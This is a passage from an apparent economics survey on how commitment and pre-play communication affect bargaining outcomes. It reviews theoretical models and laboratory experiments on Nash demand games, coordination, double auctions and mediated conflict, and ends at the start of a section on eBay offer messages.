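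Crawford's game can have a peaceful equilibrium at q = 0.9 because announcing a moderate demand costs nothing and may bind the player to it. A player who has demanded 50 probably can't withdraw the demand, which deters the opponent from asking for more. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, nobody pays to commit to 50, so nobody has that protection. If c is zero, Ellingsen and Miettinen get similar results only by also eliminating choices that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better.

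Dutta objects to the fixed probability of success. We can easily imagine something that forces a player to hold to a demand, but it is harder to see what would force a player to back down regardless of what the opponent does. If both players are free to back down and one does, the other would rather hold.

### When the costs are known

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, removed the uncertainty by assuming that both players know in advance the cost of backing down, which rises with the size of the retreat. The game has a single, efficient equilibrium, so the stalemate disappears. Schelling's advantage remains, because a player's share rises with their own marginal cost of backing down.

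Muthoo used Nash's bargaining solution to settle what happens after a clash. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gets similar results from Crawford's choice between holding and conceding. Player 1 pays k1 for each unit conceded and player 2 pays k2. In equilibrium (leaving aside strategies that randomise), the demands z1 and z2 add up to exactly the whole pie, and

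k2/(1 + k1) ≤ z2/z1 ≤ (1 + k2)/k1.

With k1 = k2 = 1, player 1 can get anything from 33 to 67 out of 100. If k1 rises to 3, the range becomes 60 to 80.

Incompatible demands can't be an equilibrium here because the players can predict how a clash would end. If player 2 is going to concede, player 2 could have asked for the smaller share at the start and avoided the penalty. If both are going to hold, either could have asked for what the other left, which is always more than zero because the model doesn't allow anyone to demand the entire pie.

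Very unequal splits fail for a different reason. Suppose k1 = k2 = 1 and the players are about to settle on 80–20. If player 2 demands 50 instead, the demands exceed the total by 30. Conceding would give player 2 the original 20 minus a penalty of 30, so player 2 will hold. Player 1 can still concede and get 50 minus the penalty of 30, which is better than nothing, so player 2 gets 50. Player 1's demand of 80 left player 2 with so little to lose that a modest penalty was enough to make player 2 unwilling to concede. This doesn't work against a 50–50 split, because player 2 would have to demand more than 100 to be unwilling to concede.

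In real disputes, people often learn how costly it is to withdraw a demand only after making it. Dutta describes a conflict between the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand which side the public would support. Huge rallies then showed that Hazare had more to lose by retreating, and the government gave way.

Making the costs public after the players make their demands isn't enough to prevent an impasse. If backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie, equilibria with a risk of impasse exist for every q, even when both players are sure to face the same cost. If costs in between are also possible and the players observe them almost exactly, no equilibrium has a risk of impasse when both face the same cost. The same is true when their costs are independent, provided that high costs are likely enough.

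With such costs, a larger demand is less likely to succeed, because it leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding and so makes the opponent more likely to hold. Ellingsen and Miettinen's fixed q rules this effect out, and all-or-nothing costs allow equilibria without it. Whether the size of a demand affects its chance of success seems to matter more for the prediction than whether anyone can commit at all.

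### Repeated bargaining and fair commitments

Players who fail to agree can often try again. In Dutta's 2023 model, the costs of conceding are known and apply only within a round, so players can lower their demands in the next round without penalty. If players always abandon a plan when another plan they might follow would be better for both, they agree immediately. Without that assumption, they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that last across rounds and lapse at random, and finds a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

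*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who bargain over a new pie each period. Each can stay flexible or, at a small cost, commit to a demand of at least half. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's pie. If both stay flexible, they follow the status quo, the most recent division they carried out.

A flexible player who faces a demand for everything therefore loses today's pie and also sets a precedent of 100–0, which hurts them later. Committing to 50 protects against this, because if the opponent demands 100, the demands clash and the old status quo remains. But if both players were certain to commit to 50, either could avoid the cost of committing by staying flexible, which would tempt the other to demand everything. In Pei's equilibrium the players therefore randomise, though only slightly.

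For example, suppose players care only about average earnings, each period counts 1% less than the one before, and a commitment costs 1% of the pie. In Pei's equations, players who start from an equal status quo each commit to half about 99% of the time, stay flexible about 1% of the time, and demand everything about 0.02% of the time. As players become more patient and the cost of commitment falls, they come to divide the pie fairly in almost all periods.

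The result depends on today's concessions affecting tomorrow's status quo. If the status quo changes only for reasons the players can't influence, they again commit only to demanding the whole pie. Pei proves only that fair equilibria exist. The same game also has equilibria in which, once one player's status quo share reaches 100%, both players demand everything most of the time and destroy most of what they could have shared.

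## Human experiments in which both sides know the stakes

Laboratory experimenters can give every pair the same game, let only some pairs talk before choosing, and compare the results. When both players know the total and each other's fallback, neither can use a message to hide or reveal what a deal is worth. Any effect of talk must then come from what the players expect of each other or how they come to feel about each other.

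### Chat and contracts before a demand

Feltovich and Swierzbinski modified the Nash demand game by letting one of the two players opt out and take an outside option. Some pairs played this game without talking, some could chat first, and some could also sign binding contracts.

A player who doubts the other can take the outside option rather than risk a clash. Suppose the option is worth 30 out of 100, a clash pays nothing, and the player would otherwise demand 50. Demanding 50 is then better than opting out only if the player thinks the two demands are more than 60% likely to be compatible. How often people opt out therefore depends partly on how much they trust the other side to make a compatible demand.

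Feltovich and Swierzbinski used the three conditions to separate two types of strategic uncertainty, coordination and rationality. Chat should reduce the coordination type, because the players can agree on one split. It reduces the rationality type less, because a player who has agreed to 50 can still demand 60 out of greed or confusion. A signed contract removes that risk. If only the coordination type mattered, contracts would add little to chat.

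Moving from no talk to chat raised efficiency and reduced both opting out and under-demanding, and moving from chat to contracts improved results further. Without talk, people may ask for less to protect themselves, and they have less need to do so after agreeing on "50 each".

It is harder to say how much each kind of uncertainty contributed. A contract contains exact numbers, and the other player has to accept them. Two people who have only written "let's be fair" may have different splits in mind, and a contract would expose the difference. Some of the extra benefit of contracts could therefore come from better coordination, not just from protection against a partner who breaks their word.

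Talk and contracts also affected which agreements people reached. In Anbarci and Feltovich's summary of the earlier experiment, the demand game's greater uncertainty led to fewer agreements and moved them closer to 50–50. Even when one side has a valuable alternative, 50–50 is the easiest split to guess, though it may not be the one either player considers most reasonable.

### One minute of messages

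In *When Norms are Abandoned*, an experiment with 114 students in Japan, Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025) measured the effect of a short chat. Each student first chose a preferred rule for dividing money. The students then did a dull task, moving sliders on a screen, and the better performer in each pair received an endowment of 400, 500 or 600 yen. The other received 100, 200 or 300 yen. The computer combined and multiplied the two endowments to make a shared pot of between 1,000 and 2,000 yen. If the pair failed to agree on how to split the pot, each student got only their endowment.

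Students could choose among three rules. The table applies them to a pot of 2,000 yen and endowments of 400 and 100.

| Rule | High contributor gets | Low contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division: half the pot each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gain: the endowment plus half the profit | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division: in proportion to endowments | 1,600 | 400 |

If two students had chosen the same rule and both stuck to it, the computer divided the pot by that rule. All other pairs had to bargain. Depending on the session, they made simultaneous demands without talking, exchanged messages for one minute before making demands, or had three minutes to send messages and offers freely. Each student played eight rounds with changing partners.

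| | Demands, no talk | Demands after one minute of messages | Three minutes of messages and offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pot received, all pairs | 77% | 91% | 95% |
| Share of the pot received, pairs that bargained | 72% | 89% | 95% |
| Students who abandoned a shared rule | 20% | 25% | 35% |

Agreement rates followed the same order, and all the differences between conditions in agreement rates and payoffs were statistically significant. In some rounds of free bargaining, every pair reached a deal.

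These percentages understate the failures, because pairs that clashed still kept their endowments. At the midpoints of the ranges, a pair's endowments total 700 yen and the pot is 1,500 yen, so a clash costs the pair about 53% of the pot. If clashes caused all of the losses among pairs that bargained, about 53% of pairs clashed without talk, about 21% clashed after a minute of messages, and about 9% reached an impasse with free offers. These are rough upper estimates, since part of the loss in the demand games probably came from pairs demanding too little. They still suggest that one minute of messages prevented more than half of the failures.

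The comparison probably understates how much talking would help complete strangers. Before bargaining, each student knew which rule the other had chosen, so even those who couldn't talk had a clue about what the other person considered fair.

The tests may also overstate how precise the results are. The same students bargained repeatedly within a few sessions, so one student's habits could affect many pairs. This probably doesn't change the direction of the result, because the gap between talk and no talk is large.

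### Talk also encouraged people to bargain

Talk also made students less willing to accept a division the rules would have given them automatically. The raw difference between the two demand games is small (20% against 25%). After Pham and colleagues adjusted for endowments, rules and other factors, students were 17 percentage points more likely to abandon a shared rule when they could exchange messages (p = 0.06). When they could also make offers, the difference from the silent game was 24 points, a much clearer result statistically.

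Messages had the largest effect on students who had chosen equal division. They were 39 percentage points more likely to abandon it when they could talk, although this estimate rests on only 66 observations. Among those who had chosen either of the other two rules, messages made no statistically significant difference.

Students picked a division rule before they knew who would earn the larger endowment, and those who later abandoned their rule were mostly those who did worse under it. High contributors made every request to bargain in pairs where both students had chosen equal division, while low contributors started 42 of the 43 negotiations in pairs where both had chosen proportional division. Nine out of ten students with the smallest endowment rejected the proportional rule they had originally preferred.

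Following a shared rule was safe, while bargaining risked a clash. Being able to talk reduced that risk, which made it more attractive to try for a better share. Talk seems to have created more disputes but made each one much less likely to end in a clash. The results for all pairs, which include those that could have avoided bargaining, show that the second effect was larger.

When students decided whether to bargain, they already knew whether they would be able to talk, so the pairs that bargained in one condition may differ from those that bargained in another. Comparing all pairs, whether or not they bargained, avoids this problem and shows almost the same benefit from messages, 14 points instead of 17.

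Free bargaining did even better than the one-minute chat, but the two differed in several ways. Students bargaining freely had three times as long, they could accept a specific offer, and the computer allowed only offers that fitted within the pot, so we can't attribute the improvement over chat to offers alone.

### One speaker or two

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) varied who could speak. Battle of the Sexes works like the exact-match variant of the 40/60 game, in which one player must take the larger share and the other the smaller, or neither earns anything.

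Players could send only a statement of which action they planned to take. Nothing bound them to it.

| Who could send messages | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player | 95% |

Ellingsen and Östling give the 48% figure for this experiment. Crawford's survey gives a lower figure, 41%, based on several experiments by the same team. Against the 48% baseline, one round of two-way messages raised coordination by only seven percentage points.

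A lone speaker does well because the listener cannot make a competing announcement. Charness notes that the speaker also has no reason to deceive the listener here, because a false message would cost the speaker money too.

When both players speak, they can make rival claims and still not know who will give way. A second and third round of talk help because they give one player a chance to back down. Crawford judged the results very close to what Farrell's model predicts.

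The two-way condition may have done as well as it did partly because some players stayed silent. Ellingsen and Östling note that 27% of players in the two-way condition sent no message, compared with 5% of speakers in the one-way condition. If players chose silence independently, exactly one person would have spoken in about 39% of the two-way pairs, and those pairs would in effect have been playing the one-way game. If they coordinated more often than average, the pairs in which both spoke must have coordinated less than 55% of the time.

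### Who gains from one-way talk?

One-way talk gives the speaker the larger share, but the listener may also be better off than in a two-way exchange. Suppose the prizes are 60 and 40, and players coordinate as often as in the experiment, which was 95% of the time with one-way talk and 55% with one round of two-way messages. A listener who gets the smaller prize whenever they coordinate earns 0.95 × 40 = 38 on average. With two-way messages, if each player gets the two prizes equally often, each earns 0.55 × 50 = 27.5.

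With prizes of 75 and 25, however, the listener earns about 24 and would rather have a chance to speak. The listener benefits from staying silent only when the larger prize is less than about two and a half times the smaller one. Before a coin toss decides who speaks, both players prefer one-way talk, whatever the prizes, if they care only about their average earnings.

In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) also found higher payoffs with one-way talk in a version of the game where players had private information.

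The evidence that two-way talk works better than one-way talk when players need reassurance rather than a tie-breaker is less consistent than Crawford's survey suggests. Ellingsen and Östling describe a later Stag Hunt experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, with somewhat different payoffs, in which 34% of pairs reached the better outcome with two-way messages and 52% with one-way messages. Clark, Kay and Sefton got 70% with two-way messages in one version of the Stag Hunt but only 19% in a more standard version. In the standard version, players cared more about what their partner did, whatever they themselves had planned, and were less ready to believe a promising message.

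Participants in all these experiments also played repeatedly. They met new partners, but they could learn from earlier rounds how people in the room used messages, so the results are weaker evidence about what two people do the first time they face such a game.

### Settling a tie by chat

People talking in ordinary language can easily agree on a fair way to choose the winner, which a menu of intended actions doesn't let them do. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, saw many pairs do this. They gave 112 participants in Norwich 22 bargaining problems. In each one, two people had two minutes to choose from two or three possible pairs of payoffs, such as 50–50, 40–120 and 120–40. Both could chat and propose outcomes freely. A deal became binding when both clicked on the same outcome, and neither earned anything if time ran out.

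Many pairs realised that both unequal outcomes paid more in total than the equal one, but they disagreed about who should get the 120. They usually settled this by playing rock-paper-scissors in the chat. The result wasn't binding, so the loser could have kept clicking on the other outcome until time ran out, but losers almost always accepted the result.

The same method would solve the 40/60 demand game. If the players use a fair draw to decide who gets 60, they collect the full 100 and each expects 50, compared with 40 in the mixed equilibrium without talk. The loser has a reason to comply, because against someone who demands 60, demanding 40 earns 40 and demanding 60 earns nothing. The players in Farrell's model can't do this because they can only announce what they intend to demand.

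But participants almost never played rock-paper-scissors when there was only one unequal outcome, say 40–120 against 50–50. In the first case, the two unequal outcomes were mirror images, so rock-paper-scissors treated both players alike. Here it would decide whether one particular player wins a lot or both get the same, and participants apparently didn't see that as a tie to be broken.

Because every pair could chat, this experiment doesn't show how much chat improved their results, but it does show a use of talk that the 1989 experiment ruled out by design. In *Communication and Cooperation*, Cooper and Kühn found a similar limitation in repeated games, where giving players more rounds of messages from a fixed menu did not increase cooperation. They concluded that such menus are a poor substitute for chat. The 55% success rate with two-way announcements is therefore probably not a good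 estimate of what two people could achieve by talking freely.

### Does talk lead to equal splits?

Two further experiments on groups found that it often does. In *The role of communication in fair division with subjective claims* (Gantner, Horn and Kerschbamer, 2019), three participants earned contributions to a joint profit and then divided it. Their contributions were worth more combined than separately, so they could reasonably disagree about who deserved what. Some groups could not talk, while others could chat as a group, in private pairs, or in whichever of these ways they preferred.

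The groups used four different procedures to divide the money. In the one closest to the Nash demand game, each person states only their own claim. If the claims fit, everyone gets what they asked for. If they don't, each person pays a fine equal to the excess times a multiplier greater than one. For example, suppose the multiplier is 1.5 and three people each claim 40 out of 100. The claims exceed the total by 20, so each person pays a fine of 30 and keeps 10. This small excess destroys 70 of the 100, whereas Nash's rule with fallbacks of zero would destroy all of it.

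Communication increased efficiency under every procedure. It also produced more equal splits, and people considered the outcomes fairer. The choice of chat channel made little difference to these results, even though some procedures allowed two people to conspire against the third. Such conspiracies paid well, but participants rarely attempted them. When people could choose between private and group chat, they mostly used group chat.

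Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental Nash program*, also found more equal divisions with chat. Their participants bargained in groups over how to share what they could earn by cooperating. All groups could change their offers or demands repeatedly, but only some could also send free-form messages. The Shapley value, a standard way of rewarding contributions, pays each person their average contribution over every possible order of joining the group. In a three-player example very similar to the games in the experiment, it gives about 27, 37 and 37 out of 100. An equal division gives everyone 33, which is a little less for the stronger players but much easier to propose.

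This evidence seems to conflict with Feltovich and Swierzbinski's experiment, where agreements moved towards 50–50 in the more uncertain game. But talking can make equal splits either less common or more common. People who can't talk may choose 50–50 because it is the safest guess, and talking lets them agree on something else. Talking also makes an equal split easier to propose and a selfish one harder to defend. Which effect is larger should depend on how people would have divided the money without talking, and on whether they see an unequal division as deserved.

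Pham and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Half-and-half proposals were common in the messages, but some students argued that equal gain was the fairest of the three rules. The students had worked for their endowments, and this rule returned the endowments before dividing the rest equally. Equal gain was also the rule closest to 46% of the demands and to 52% of the deals in free bargaining. But Pham and colleagues combined the two demand games for this comparison, so the figures don't show whether messages moved students towards equal gain.

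Galeotti and colleagues found that when people could chat, more pairs chose an unequal outcome as the equal one became smaller. Nearly all pairs chose 80–80 when the alternatives were 40–120 and 120–40, but in some problems more than half chose an unequal outcome. Most pairs avoided 50–50 when both players could get at least 60 by accepting inequality, even if one of them then got 240.

In most of the problems, more pairs also chose the equal outcome when there were two unequal alternatives, one favouring each player, than when there was only one. Adding 120–40 to a choice between 50–50 and 40–120 made 50–50 look like a compromise between two competing claims, but it gave players no new reason to value equal earnings for their own sake.

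The decision rule also matters. Gantner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Agranov and Tergiman in which several people bargained under majority rule and chat did not make divisions more equal. Gantner and colleagues' own procedure required everyone to agree, so no one could safely ignore a person who objected.

Talk may not help at all in very unequal settings. In *When Talking Doesn't Help*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2023) studied a competitive contracting market in which some participants received little of the surplus and responded with counterproductive behaviour. Letting the parties communicate did not make outcomes more efficient. The market differs from a demand game in many ways, but the result suggests that talk may be less useful when the problem is resentment about the division rather than uncertainty about what the other side will do.

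### What people say

In *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, Crawford (2018) distinguishes messages about private information, messages about a player's intentions, and messages that explain or give reasons for a decision. In a division game with known stakes, players have little private information to share, but they can still name a split, promise to respect it, argue for it, or simply be friendly.

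Gantner and colleagues examined the chats in their experiment and found that about three quarters of groups agreed on the first proposal anyone made. This was true of equal and unequal proposals, although unequal proposals that reflected people's contributions met more resistance. In private chats, people were more likely to propose whichever version of fairness benefited them most.

First proposals may have done so well because the first number worked as an anchor or a focal point, or because the people who spoke first proposed what they thought the others already wanted. The experimenters didn't choose the first proposals at random, so the chat records aren't enough to separate these explanations.

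The same problem affects other studies of what people say. Gantner and colleagues cite work by McGinn and colleagues in which competitive arguments were associated with more unequal divisions and talk about fairness with equal ones. The arguments may have changed people's minds, but the same link would appear if they had no effect, because people who already want an equal split are more likely to talk about fairness.

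### Naming a split, promising and building rapport

Comparing groups that can chat with groups that can't measures the combined effect of everything people do in a conversation. To measure the effect of one part, researchers have to remove the others.

Crawford's survey describes an experiment that comes close to testing the effect of naming a split. Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio did not let their players talk, but gave them a public, nonbinding suggestion about how to play. Players coordinated 40% of the time without a suggestion and 98% of the time when a suggestion named one of three equally good outcomes that treated them alike. They had promised each other nothing and had no chance to build a relationship, so the shared suggestion alone was enough to coordinate them.

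The suggestion worked only when it named an outcome that people found acceptable. The coordination rate was 16% when the suggested outcome was unfair and between 17% and 25% when it was inefficient. These rates were lower than the rate without a suggestion in the first game.

The 95% success rate of one-way talk may not hold for division games in general. In Battle of the Sexes, every outcome that pays anything gives one player more than the other, so a listener who resents the speaker's claim has no equal outcome to turn to. If the players can also demand 50, a listener who hears "I am taking 60" may insist on that fair split, which makes the two demands incompatible.

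The effect of promises is harder to isolate. A player who promises to demand 50 and expects the partner to do the same has a selfish reason to keep the promise, since any higher demand would cause a clash. Promising to demand 50 may therefore have no more effect than proposing it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Charness tested, where players could profit by breaking their promises, most broke them. Feltovich and Swierzbinski found that binding contracts improved on chat, which suggests that some players still doubted what their partners would do after talking. None of these demand-game experiments compared chats that allowed promises with chats that allowed only proposals.

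Rapport could matter for several reasons. Gantner and colleagues list explanations from earlier research, including that talk reminds people of shared norms, helps them understand the game, and makes them feel part of a group. They consider group identity the most influential explanation among economists. An experiment could test this explanation by letting people chat before they know anything about the game, so that they can become friendly but can't propose a split. None of the demand-game experiments did this.

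Social pressure can be strong in face-to-face bargaining. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by the economists Hoffman and Spitzer in which one player's fallback was worth about 80% of the total and the other's was worth almost nothing. Many pairs agreed to an equal split, even though it gave the stronger player about 30% of the total less than walking away would have. The players bargained in person and had to sign a record of their deal together, so we can't tell whether the stronger players gave up the money because of something the other person said or because it was harder to take more face to face.

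## Talk when each side has private information

A buyer and a seller haggling over a used car usually don't know how much there is to divide. The buyer knows the most they would pay, the seller knows the least they would accept, and the amount to divide is the gap between the two figures. They could reveal their figures, but each gets a better price by seeming less eager to trade. If both exaggerate their reluctance too much, they miss a deal that would have left both better off.

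### Demands on a hidden total

Economists often study this problem with a double auction. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise, neither earns anything.

A double auction works much like a Nash demand game. Suppose a car is worth 70 to the buyer and 50 to the seller, so a trade creates a gain of 20. A buyer who bids 55 demands 15 of that gain, and a seller who asks for 58 demands 8. The demands add up to 23, which is more than the gain, so there is no trade. The players can't check beforehand whether their demands exceed the gain, because each knows only their own value.

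When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the game has an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v and a seller with value c choose

bid = ⅔v + 8⅓ and ask = ⅔c + 25.

The bid reaches the asking price only when v − c is at least 25. Half of all pairs could gain by trading, but only 28% do. The missed trades are the least valuable ones, so the players still collect 84% of the possible gains.

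Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* that, with these values, no other bargaining rules would do better in equilibrium. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no rules can secure every worthwhile trade if players can walk away, misstate their values whenever that benefits them, and get no outside subsidy. Cheap talk before bargaining doesn't raise this limit, even when it is informative, as in a 1989 model by Farrell and Robert Gibbons that Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) describe in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*.

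### Sealed bids after a conversation

People who talk first can do better than this limit. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) compared sealed bids made after no talk, after written messages and after face-to-face conversation. According to Backus and colleagues, the equilibrium above predicted success and failure remarkably well when there was no talk. With talk, players did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face.

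Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to what they call dyadic strategies, in which the players agree on a single price that reflects both their values. If both write down 60, the bid matches the asking price, and neither loses the trade by holding out for a slightly better price.

The limit assumes that everyone lies when lying benefits them, so people who exceed it must be behaving differently. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, Saran shows that a small proportion of honest traders could be enough to exceed the limit. These traders always reveal their true values and say they are keen to trade. Possajennikov and Saran explain that the other traders then exaggerate less when they talk, because a trader who sounds too tough may lose a good deal with an honest partner.

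Possajennikov and Saran also ran a simpler experiment in which the seller's cost was 10 or 70 and the buyer's value was 30 or 90. In two sessions, pairs talked face to face for three minutes, then went to separate rooms to submit their prices.

| Buyer's value and seller's cost | Gain from trade | Traded without talk | Traded after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 80 | 85% | 94% |
| 90 and 70 | 20 | 55% | 79% |
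| 30 and 10 | 20 | 44% | 62% |

If the three combinations are equally common, these rates imply that pairs collected 73% of the possible gains without talk and 86% with it. The comparison is rough, because the people who talked played eight rounds for higher stakes, while the others played 40 rounds for lower stakes.

When each side has only two possible values, the double auction has an equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade takes place. In this experiment, talk therefore brought players closer to the theoretical limit but not past it. Whether talk "beats theory" depends partly on how much trade is theoretically possible without talk.

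Recordings of the conversations show that lies did more damage when the gain from trade was small, because there was less room for exaggeration. When the buyer's value was 90 and the seller's cost was 10, both told the truth in only 10 of 48 conversations, and buyers claimed a value of 30 in 28. Nearly all of these pairs traded anyway, because a seller with a cost of 10 still profits at a price between 10 and 30. When the buyer's value was 30 and the seller's cost was 10, pairs traded in 14 of 19 cases if both told the truth, but in only one of six if the seller claimed a cost of 70.

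Agreeing on terms didn't guarantee a trade either. In three of those 19 honest conversations, the pair reached an agreement but then submitted incompatible prices.

### Claims about strength

Players can also hide how well they would do without a deal. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had 144 participants, most of them students in New York, bargain over 100 points. The computer privately told each player whether they were strong or weak. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in some sessions and a one-in-three chance in others.

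If the players failed to agree, they fought, which shrank the total from 100 to 70. A strong player got all 70 against a weak one, while equally matched players got 35 each. A player's disagreement payoff therefore depended on both players' strength.

Under direct talk, each player first sent the other a message claiming to be strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70, or walked out. They fought if the demands added up to more than 100 or if either walked out.

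A weak player has good reason to claim to be strong. If they admit to being weak and are believed, they can expect only 30 from a strong opponent and at most 50 from a weak one. If they pass as strong, they could get 70 from a weak opponent and still accept 30 from a strong one.

In another part of the experiment, players sent their messages privately to a computer mediator, which then proposed a division or refused to mediate. Players fought if the computer refused or if either of them rejected the proposal. The computer followed rules from a 2015 model by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, who built on an idea of Myerson's. The participants saw these rules beforehand. When half the players are strong on average, the rules are:

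- **Both claim to be weak:** propose 50–50.
- **One claims to be strong and the other weak:** propose 70–30 in favour of the strong player five times out of eight, and 50–50 otherwise.
- **Both claim to be strong:** propose 50–50 half the time and refuse to mediate half the time.

If everyone tells the truth and accepts every proposal, players fight only one time in eight. The results were very different.

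| | Half strong, direct talk | Half strong, mediator | One third strong, direct talk | One third strong, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 57% | 30% | 64% |
| Pairs that avoided a fight | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| Best rate possible in theory with the mediator | – | 88% | – | 78% |

The mediator roughly doubled honesty among weak players, but the differences in peace rates between direct talk and the mediator were small and not statistically significant. Strong players were more honest than weak players under both arrangements. Over 80% of them said they were strong when half the players were strong, and over 65% did when a third were.

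The experiment doesn't show whether direct talk was better than silence. Every session began with ten rounds without messages, but Casella and colleagues treated these as practice and did not compare them with the later rounds.

### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

The mediator's rules work by hiding information. A strong player who knew that the opponent was weak would reject 50, because fighting would yield 70. The same player would accept 50 against another strong player, because fighting would yield only 35. The mediator sometimes proposes 50–50 in both situations so that the strong player can't tell whether the opponent is weak or strong.

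The numbers leave no room for error. Suppose half the players are strong and everyone tells the mediator the truth. When a strong player receives a 50–50 proposal, the chance that the opponent is strong is 4/7, and the chance that the opponent is weak is 3/7. Fighting then pays

4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50,

exactly the same as accepting.

Weak players are also indifferent between honesty and lying. A weak player who tells the truth gets 50 against a weak opponent and 37.5 on average against a strong one. A weak player who claims to be strong gets 62.5 against a weak opponent and 25 against a strong one. Both strategies average 43.75. The mediator's refusals reduce the liar's payoff against a strong opponent, because a weak player gets nothing from fighting a strong one. If the mediator never refused, weak players would do better by lying.

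Now suppose only 57% of weak players tell the truth and the rest claim to be strong. When 50–50 is proposed, the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 43% to 46%. Fighting then pays a strong player about 51, just enough to make rejecting better than accepting 50. Once strong players expect each other to reject, accepting makes a difference only against a weak opponent, and in that case fighting pays 20 more than accepting. In theory, therefore, any lying leads every strong player to reject 50–50.

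In practice, strong players accepted just under 60% of 50–50 proposals, which is more than the theory predicts once some people lie. But those who had told the truth still rejected over a third. Rejecting a proposal changes a player's own payoff little on average, but the pair loses 30 points whenever a rejection leads to a fight. Weak players who kept claiming to be strong also made the mediator refuse more often.

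When only a third of players were strong, the mediator did not hide from an honest strong player whether the opponent was strong or weak. It either proposed a 70–30 split or refused to propose any. Some strong players still told the mediator they were weak and then rejected the 50–50 split it proposed. They lost nothing by doing this, since a strong player gets 70 from a weak one either by agreement or by fighting, but the weak player lost the 30 that a 70–30 agreement would have given. Casella and colleagues suggest that these strong players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

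Participants who acted as mediators did worse than the computer. With human mediators, pairs avoided a fight 50% of the time when half the players were strong and 40% when a third were. Players could not be sure how a human mediator would respond to a message, and the mediators had no long-term reputation to protect by refusing.

More honest messages therefore help only if people respond to them with compatible choices. In this game, honestly admitting weakness can make fighting more attractive to a strong opponent. By contrast, telling an opponent you plan to demand 50 makes 50 their best reply.

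### When honesty costs little

Many more people told the truth in the experiment by Cabrales and colleagues, in which 144 students in York played a version of the Battle of the Sexes. A player earned £1 if the pair settled on that player's preferred outcome and either 65p or 90p if it settled on the other's. Only the player knew which amount applied. When one player would earn 65p for giving way and the other 90p, the pair earned more in total if the 90p player gave way.

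Players could announce only whether their amount was 65p or 90p.

| Who could send messages | Truthful messages | Pairs that coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 52% |
| Both players | 78% | 63% |
| One player | 81% | 69% |

A lone speaker with a 90p second choice has a reason to lie. If the listener believes a claim of 65p and gives way, the speaker earns £1 instead of 90p. Yet 79% of these speakers told the truth, and most of those who did then gave way.

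When both players spoke, honesty helped only if their amounts differed. When both were honest, pairs with different amounts reached the best joint outcome 77% of the time. Pairs with the same amount coordinated 52% of the time, no better than players who couldn't talk, because players who know that both would lose 10p still don't know who should lose it. With one speaker, players can always follow a simple rule in which the speaker gives way after announcing 90p and the listener gives way after hearing 65p.

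The advantage of one-way talk over two-way talk is less certain than the advantage of talk over silence. The difference in payoffs between one-way and two-way talk was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level across all 20 rounds (p = 0.08), but it was in the second half (p = 0.04).

A 90p speaker who lies successfully gains only 10p, whereas a weak player in the conflict game can get 70 points instead of 50 by passing as strong. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 80% honesty in one experiment and 30% in the other. The games also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how quickly honesty falls as the reward for lying rises.

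### Numbers or free text

The players in both experiments chose their messages from short menus. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested whether this restriction matters. A sender saw a secret target between −100 and 100 and sent a message to a receiver, who then picked a number. The receiver earned more by picking a number close to the target, but the sender wanted one 40 or 80 points above it. Some senders could only choose a number on a slider, while others could write anything.

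The two players' interests partly overlap. Suppose the target is 20 and the sender wants 100. Every choice from 20 to 100 gives the pair the same total and affects only how it is split. A choice outside that range costs both of them money. Better information can therefore prevent such losses even though the players still disagree about the division.

Minozzi and Woon found that receivers' choices followed the target more closely when senders wrote free text than when they sent numbers, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. They had expected people to reveal less in free text, because words make it easy to be vague. When the players' interests were further apart, free text raised the share of choices inside the range by about 17 percentage points. Senders also earned $1.16 more on average in these cases, while receivers' earnings barely changed.

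Most written messages (72%) still gave a precise number. Senders appealed to fairness in 16% of messages and to honesty in 11%, as in "Your target is 75, but can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee". The precise numbers people wrote were more accurate than those they chose on the slider. One reason may be that a sender who didn't want to reveal the target could write something vague instead of inventing a number.

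The experiment had only 74 participants, in three sessions for each type of message. It also can't show whether free text prevents incompatible demands, because only the receiver makes a choice that affects the payoffs. Still, its results suggest that experiments with numerical menus may underestimate how much information people would share in ordinary language.

### Adding messages to offers on eBay

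Until May 2016, people bargaining on eBay's German site could exchange only numbers. A buyer could offer less than the listed price, and the seller could accept, decline or make a counter-offer. On 23 May, eBay began letting website users attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer. Buyers using the mobile app couldn't do this.

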